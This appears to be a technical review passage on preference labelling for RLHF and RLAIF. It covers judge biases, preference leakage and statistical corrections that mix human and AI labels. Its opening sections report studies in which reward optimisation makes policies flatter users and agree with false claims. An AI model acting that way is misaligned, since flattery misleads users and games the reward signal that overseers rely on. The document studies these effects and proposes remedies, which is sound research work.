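A small bias in the labels can become a large one in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show why, starting from the best possible policy under the usual objective of reward minus a penalty for change:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose some answers flatter the user and some correct a mistake, and the rewards are spread out in the same way in both groups, except that flattering answers score Δ higher. Then

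new odds of flattery = old odds × exp(βΔ)

If Δ is 0.5, a flattering answer wins 62% of comparisons with an otherwise equal one. If the starting policy flatters 20% of the time, the trained policy does so 29% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 4 and 93% with β = 8. A modest bias in the labels can therefore produce a policy that flatters almost every time. The same calculation applies to padding, markdown or any other feature with a reward advantage.

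Training cannot amplify flattery in a policy that never flatters to begin with. If it sometimes does, strong optimisation can increase flattery even when flattering answers score lower on average, because a few with extremely high rewards can dominate. Using a reward model to choose the best of many answers has a similar effect, which grows with the number of answers.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this kind of amplification with AI feedback. For each of 20 values, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a rubric that emphasised the value and another with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. They gave the trained models about 3,300 messages with claims already labelled for validity, and an AI grader checked whether the models agreed when they shouldn't have. On examples that people had also labelled, the grader gave the same label about 92% of the time.

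| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement with the emphasised value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

The gap was still growing when training stopped. By then it was positive for all 20 values, and largest for supportiveness, at almost six points. The researchers had picked values likely to encourage flattery, though. With 20 random values, the gap was positive for some and negative for others. Part of the gap also came from the opposite rubrics reducing flattery. Rubrics that emphasised the values raised it by only two points compared with a neutral rubric. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach a policy to flatter, but not how often this happens in practice.

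Studies in which people judged the final policy suggest that the harm depends on the task. In HRLAIF, the policy trained on GPT-3.5's unaided labels gave fewer satisfactory answers, but Google's study found no such harm for summaries and helpful dialogue. GPT-3.5 was labelling responses to many questions it could not answer, so presentation could influence its choices more.

### Why a related judge misses the problem

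If the model that supplied the training data also evaluates the finished policy, it will tend to rate highly whatever the policy learned from it. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training two copies of a model, one on data from GPT-4o and one on data from Gemini 1.5, and using both GPT-4o and Gemini as judges to compare them. Each copy's related judge is the model that supplied its data. The leakage score is how far a copy's win rate with its related judge exceeds its average win rate across both judges, as a percentage of that average. A copy that wins 60% of comparisons with the related judge and 40% with the other has an average of 50%, so it exceeds its average by 10 points and scores 20%.

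| How the judge was related to the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| It wrote the answers that the policy imitated | 23.6% |
| A model trained on its answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| An older or newer relative wrote them | 2.8% |
| It supplied only preference labels, used for DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is the closest to RLAIF. If the average win rate is 50%, a score of 5.2% means that the related judge gives the policy a 52.6% win rate and the other judge gives it 47.4%. This bias is much smaller than with imitation, but large enough to reverse a close comparison. The scores also vary between models. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two sources, imitation produced almost no leakage.

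The judges couldn't reliably recognise answers from the models they had helped train, so asking a judge whether it has a conflict of interest would not help. A small classifier was 82% accurate at identifying which of three sources a policy had learned from, which suggests that the training data left recognisable traces in the policy's answers. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Familiar style therefore seems to cause part of the bias, as in Awuni and colleagues' experiment.

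Using a judge from another company reduces this problem, but the judge may still share biases with the labeller. If both rate markdown too highly, the judge will overrate a policy that has learned to put everything in bullet points.

### What the remedies achieve

Averaging the labels from both orders removes a constant preference for one position. Soumik tested a simpler version that records a tie when the two verdicts differ. Agreement with people rose by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points on MT-Bench, but fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive. The fall is less worrying than it looks because LLMBar always has a better answer, so every tie counts as a mistake, while a single query would get about half of the tied pairs right by luck. In reward training, a tie only pushes the two scores closer together. The main drawback is lost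 information, since more than half of the pairs in Awuni and colleagues' experiment would become ties.

Some models labelled much better when asked to reason before choosing. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench, and its accuracy on LLMBar rose from 74% to 87%. The other four models gained two points or less on MT-Bench. Reasoning also reduced the bias towards markdown, but only from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference.

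A written rubric had less effect on its own, changing agreement on MT-Bench by between −1.0 and +2.2 points. It also lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by eight points. Soumik's strongest method for MT-Bench combined a rubric, reasoning and both orders, which raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. Yet Claude's bias towards markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, which a developer who looked only at agreement would have missed.

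Other remedies change the reward instead of the label. Zhong and colleagues list length-controlled rewards among the methods developers have tried. The simplest version estimates how much the reward rises with each extra word and subtracts that amount. But if longer answers are better partly because they are more complete, this correction also penalises completeness. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop flattery from rising above its level in the starting policy. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect when an answer endorses a false belief.

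Using several unrelated labellers works well to offset preferences that differ between them. In a panel with one judge from each of Awuni and colleagues' four families, one judge favours each family, so the advantages roughly cancel. The choice of judges matters, since unbalanced panels changed 18.5% of outcomes. Mixing models with different length biases should help in the same way.

A panel can't remove a bias that all its members share. The average of their scores is

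true score + shared bias + average of individual errors

Adding labellers shrinks the last term but leaves the shared bias unchanged, and majority voting can make that bias worse. Suppose three labellers each independently choose a markdown answer over the same answer in plain text 85% of the time. At least two of them will choose it 94% of the time, so the panel's verdicts are more consistent than any one labeller's but also more biased.

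Removing a bias that the whole panel shares requires information from outside the panel, such as human labels or objective checks. Li and colleagues compared several remedies on pairs that people had already judged, with GPT-4 as the labeller. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured related models than unrelated ones. Reasoning reduced this difference from 17.8 points to 15.6, while warning GPT-4 about the bias and paraphrasing the answers each increased it slightly. The best method estimated the bias from a separate set of examples and corrected for it, reducing the difference to 7.3 points.

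## Combining a few human labels with many cheap ones

A few hundred or a few thousand human labels can reveal a bias that every AI labeller shares. Developers can have people label the pairs an AI labeller has probably got wrong (routing), use human labels to learn how it errs (calibration), or use them to remove its average error from a result (statistical correction). One set of human labels rarely serves all three purposes, because calibration and correction normally need pairs picked at random, while routing picks unusual ones.

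### Sending people the hard pairs

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to decide which pairs people should judge. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the reward model trains on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how far the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice above the other response. A large lead means the label fits the pattern of GPT-4o's other labels, while a lead near zero or below suggests a mistake.

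The method flips GPT-4o's label, without human review, on the pairs where the reward model contradicts it most strongly. People label the next most doubtful pairs, which make up 1% of the full dataset in each round. The method then trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels where the preferred response scored well above the other, and the cycle repeats.

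The table shows trained policies' win rates (%) against their starting versions, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the two mixed conditions, people supplied 6% of the labels for dialogue and 7% for summaries.

| Source of labels | Dialogue (HH-RLHF) | Summaries (TL;DR) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on routed pairs | 58.1 | 62.3 |
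| Human labels only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

For HH-RLHF, 6% is about 9,700 labels instead of 161,000. Routing also raised the reward model's preference accuracy on that dataset from 74.7% to 89.6%. Repeating human labels and removing doubtful AI labels were essential. In a similar test, five rounds of human labelling brought accuracy to only 75.8% without these steps, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

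However, Xu and colleagues had altered the "human" labels in this experiment. They first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every label it contradicted (25% of them for HH-RLHF and 20% for TL;DR), because the originals contain many mistakes. The resulting labels all match one reward model's predictions, so another reward model can learn them far more easily than real ones. Real annotators would also make most of their mistakes on close pairs, which routing tends to send them. The experiment therefore shows that routing can recover a clean set of labels cheaply, but producing that set took all the original human labels.

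Sending people only the pairs the reward model is unsure about can also miss systematic labelling errors. If GPT-4o always prefers markdown, the reward model learns to prefer it too and scores the wrongly preferred responses far above the alternatives, so people don't review those pairs. To catch such errors, RLTHF has people check a small sample of the pairs with large score gaps, under 0.1% of the data, and rewrite GPT-4o's instructions if they often disagree with its labels.

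*Hybrid Preferences* (2025), by Miranda, Wang and colleagues, uses pairs that have both human and AI labels to learn which pairs to send to people, so it can in principle find prompts on which the AI labeller is consistently wrong. It trains a model to predict the quality of the reward model that would result from any split of the pairs between people and the AI labeller, then searches for the best split. The resulting mixtures gave better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

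Statisticians make the same choice based on how much information a label provides. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* analyses a simple reward model in which this information is p(1 − p) multiplied by the square of the difference between the two responses' features, where p is the chance that the first response wins. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.09 for a pair that one response wins 90% of the time. Close pairs are therefore the most informative, unless they are close because the responses are nearly identical. Some methods also choose the annotator, since a label from someone unreliable on the topic provides less information.

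### Learning how the cheap labeller errs

Suppose AI labels favour system A over system B in 62% of 10,000 pairs. People and the AI labeller have both judged another 500 pairs, drawn at random from the same source. On these, the AI labeller favours A 61% of the time and people favour A 54% of the time. When the AI labeller picks A, people agree in 86% of cases. When it picks B, people prefer A in 4%. A simple calibration applies these rates to the large set:

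0.62 × 0.86 + 0.38 × 0.04 = 0.55

These rates depend on how often people prefer A. Suppose people prefer a new version of A in 70% of pairs, and the AI labeller still picks A in 97% of the pairs where people prefer A and in 18% of those where they prefer B. It will favour A in 73% of pairs, and the old calibration turns this into 64%, which is six points too low. Working backwards from the 97% and 18% gives the right answer, (0.73 − 0.18) / (0.97 − 0.18) = 0.70. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) examines both approaches on Chatbot Arena votes, using a tenth of each set of pairs for calibration. Each set had fewer than 500 pairs, so each calibration used 41 to 49 human labels.

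Even the second approach fails if the labeller treats the new system differently, for instance because that system's style is closer to the labeller's own. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are fragile for this reason. Having people label some output from each model in the comparison fixes this.

Human labels can also go into the AI labeller's prompt as examples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* includes up to eight examples for each pair, along with the guidelines its human annotators used. The evidence for this approach is mixed. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), putting examples in the prompt did worse than adjusting the AI's verdicts afterwards. Even an ordinary logistic regression fitted to a few human labels improved accuracy and calibration.

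Unbalanced examples can add bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested an AI judge that accepts or rejects single answers. When most of its examples were acceptances, it accepted far too many answers, and measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 points. Examples skewed equally far towards rejection did not have this effect.

A few trusted labels can also show whether a correction is needed. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adjusted AI verdicts for length on summaries that people had scored. People gave longer summaries higher scores, so the adjustment lowered success at identifying the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

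### Correcting an average

Prediction-powered inference skips the model of the labeller's errors and subtracts their average. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits the method to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) and cites a growing literature that applies it to AI evaluation. The estimate is the AI average on the large set plus the average human-minus-AI difference on the small one:

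62% + (54% − 61%) = 55%

The AI labeller can be biased in any direction and the estimate will still be right on average, provided the 500 pairs are a random sample of the same population. Its precision depends on how often the two kinds of label disagree. If d is that share, the variance of the estimate is

0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000 + (d − 0.07²) / 500

With d = 0.10, the variance of the combined estimate is 0.000214, which gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Matching that without AI labels would take about 1,160 human labels. With d = 0.25, the variance is 0.000514, and the combined estimate is no better than the 500 human labels alone.

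Power tuning gives the AI labels less weight when they are poor. The estimate above can be written as 54% + (62% − 61%), which is the human result plus an adjustment from the AI labels. Power tuning multiplies that adjustment by a number estimated from the sample, usually between 0 and 1. At 25% disagreement, the best multiplier is about 0.5, and the estimate is as precise as one from 650 human labels.

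The benefit of adding AI labels is limited, however many the developer collects. If the two systems are evenly matched, unlimited AI labels multiply the value of the human sample by at most 1 / (1 − (2a − 1)²), where a is the rate at which the AI labeller agrees with individual human labels.

| Agreement with individual human labels | Greatest value of 500 human labels |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1,390 |
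| 80% | 780 |
| 71% | 610 |
| 68% | 570 |
| 61% | 525 |

An AI labeller can't reach the 90% row on most preference data, because people seldom agree with each other that often. The experts who compared research reports agreed 71% of the time, so an AI labeller that agreed with them as often as another expert would add the equivalent of 110 labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of human votes on about 55,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, which is equivalent to about 70 extra labels.

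If the developer knew that GPT-5.2's errors were random, 10,000 of its labels would be as useful as about 1,300 human labels for deciding which system is better. Most of that benefit is lost when the developer has to use the same 500 human labels to estimate an unknown bias. The GPT-5.2 study tries to recover some of it by training a classifier to predict where the AI model and people will agree, so that AI labels can be used mainly in those cases.

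Routed labels can't be used directly in this formula. RLTHF has people judge pairs that GPT-4o probably got wrong, so the average difference on those pairs would greatly overstate GPT-4o's bias. One solution is to select pairs at random, giving doubtful ones a higher chance, and to divide each difference by the pair's chance of selection. Newer versions of prediction-powered inference allow earlier results to influence which items people label.

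### Correcting a reward model

A win rate is a single number, but a reward model has to score every response. The seven-point difference in the example might come entirely from long answers, or from a 20-point excess on maths partly offset by a shortfall on writing. Subtracting seven points from every score would not help training, because the same responses would still score highest.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, therefore apply the correction to the training loss:

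average loss on AI labels − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The second average covers the pairs that have both labels. The bracket is zero when the two labels agree. When they disagree, the logarithms in the Bradley–Terry loss cancel, leaving the score of the response people chose minus the score of the one the AI labeller chose. The reward model therefore learns from the AI labels as usual, with an extra push towards people's choice on each pair where the AI labeller was wrong.

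If the labels disagree on 10% of 500 pairs, this push comes from only 50 pairs. The model has to learn from them what kinds of response the labeller misjudges, which is much harder than estimating an average. The extra term also has no lower limit, so a large model can keep reducing its loss by memorising those 50 pairs. Training may need early stopping or some other restraint.

Xia and colleagues apply this loss to DPO and prove a limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. One part of the limit shrinks as AI labels accumulate. Another part is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the disagreement rate and n is the number of human labels, so cutting disagreement from 40% to 10% shrinks it as much as quadrupling the human sample. The proof assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the human-labelled pairs cover the kinds of response in the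 AI-labelled set. The result is most favourable when disagreement is rare, which is unrealistic for chatbot answers because even people often disagree about them.

In their main experiments, the researchers flipped a random 40% of the human labels, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. For the last column of the table, they instead used a small Qwen model as the cheap labeller and a larger one in place of people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The figures are percentage win rates against reference answers, as judged by an AI.

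| Training labels | Summaries | Dialogue | Dialogue, two AI labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 47.8 | 44.0 | 48.3 |
| Good and cheap labels, simply mixed | 65.0 | 55.3 | 72.3 |
| Good and cheap labels, corrected | 78.8 | 67.1 | 79.1 |
| Good labels only, for every pair | 80.4 | 68.0 | 83.7 |

The correction recovered most of the loss, but the flips were random, not a systematic bias. Random flips only narrow the gaps between scores, so training harder on the mixed labels might have achieved some of the same gain. The last column is a better test, though the larger Qwen model both supplied the good labels and judged the results. A more serious problem is that no policy was trained only on the pairs with good labels, so we can't tell whether the cheap labels contributed anything.

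Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *DeDPO* for two image generators, SD1.5 and SDXL. They used human labels for 1,250 pairs and AI labels for another 3,750. The scores below come from PickScore, an automatic predictor of which images people prefer.

| Training labels | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 from Qwen, simply mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
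| 1,250 human and 3,750 from Qwen, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 from CLIP, corrected | 21.90 | 22.57 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Qwen agreed with people on about 80% of pairs, and CLIP, an older image model, on about 50%, which is no better than chance. On SDXL, corrected labels from Qwen made up for the missing human labels, while those from CLIP added nothing, as the theory predicts. But on SD1.5 the CLIP labels helped as much as the Qwen ones, so the improvement there must have another cause, such as chance or the change in the loss. On a second dataset, quadrupling the number of human labels hardly changed the score, so matching the model trained on all of them is weak evidence that the corrected labels helped.

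Adding more AI labels did not help much either. With the human labels fixed, simple mixing did best with about 8,000 AI labels and got worse with 98,000, as expected from a biased labeller. The corrected version scored 21.91 with 3,750 AI labels and 21.89 with 98,000. The correction protected it from the bias, but the small number of human labels seems to have limited what it could learn.

People did not judge the final outputs in any of these experiments, including RLTHF, but they did in a small part of *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026). That paper assigns preference labels with a probe, a small classifier applied to a language model's internal activity. A policy trained with DPO on the probe's labels did worse than one trained on 50,000 original labels, but clearly better than one trained on random labels.

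### Behaviour as the cheap signal

Prediction-powered inference could equally use clicks or mouse movements in place of AI labels, but there seem to be no published attempts, and the gains would probably be small. The random forest in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* predicted preferences from mouse and gaze data with 60.7% accuracy. At that accuracy, even unlimited recordings would make a human sample only as precise as one at most 5% larger. Heart reactions would help even less because they are so rare. If users like 60% of a chatbot's answers and give hearts to 0.1%, all of which they like, combining the hearts with a random survey would improve the survey's precision by less than 0.1%.

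Researchers have used behaviour to weight labels by confidence. In one experiment, the same forest's confidence in each predicted label determined how strongly that label influenced DPO, but the experiment did not mix in explicit labels or correct for bias. Gaze can also indicate how sure an annotator was, but weighting labels by it appears to help only slightly. Behavioural signals may be better suited to deciding which conversations go to an expert. For example, complaints could be used to select conversations for an expert to read, while a separate random sample, including users who did nothing, is used to measure the bias.

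### Choosing the human sample

The number of human labels needed depends on what the developer wants to know. Estimating a near-even win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 human labels, or about 1,240 if the developer also has 10,000 AI labels that disagree with people on 10% of pairs. A pilot of 100 pairs gives a rough estimate of the disagreement rate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning sample sizes.

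A sample for correcting a reward model should be larger and more varied. If people and the AI labeller disagree on 20% of pairs in which only one answer uses markdown, measuring the labeller's bias on such pairs to within five percentage points takes about 300 human labels. Ten such categories would take 3,000 labels, or $3,000 at a dollar each. A random sample may contain too few pairs from a rare category, such as medical questions. Developers can oversample that category and weight it back to its true share.

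It is usually better to label more pairs once than fewer pairs several times, because each new pair also adds a new prompt. But some pairs need a second human label. Otherwise a developer can't tell whether the AI labeller disagrees with people because it is wrong or because people are inconsistent.

The human labels used to measure the AI labeller's errors should also be separate from any used to train it or choose its prompt. Pham and colleagues point out that a labeller trained on the same labels will match them too closely, so the measured errors shrink towards zero and leave nothing to correct. Another set of human labels has to stay out of training altogether to test the finished reward model.

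### Why the sample goes out of date

Training changes the responses that the labeller has to judge. Suppose an AI labeller favours a policy's answers by 40 points too much when they use markdown and the alternative doesn't, and is otherwise unbiased. If such pairs make up 10% of the first sample, the average error is 4 points. The policy then learns that markdown earns reward, and the share rises to 60%. The average error is now 24 points, but a correction estimated from the first sample removes only 4.

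In theory, developers could reweight the old human labels to match the new policy. Xia and colleagues do this when their human and AI labels cover responses from different models, multiplying each pair's weight by how much more likely its responses have become. These weights quickly become too large. If every token in two 200-token answers becomes just 1% more likely, the pair counts 54 times as much as before, and a few old pairs can dominate the result. Reweighting also can't help with responses the old policy never gave.

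The developer therefore needs new human labels as the policy changes, but not a full sample every round. People could judge 100 random pairs from the current policy, which would measure the average human-minus-AI difference with a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points. That would miss a small change but easily catch the jump from 4 to 24. When the difference has clearly changed, the developer should collect a full new sample and update the reward model before training the policy further.
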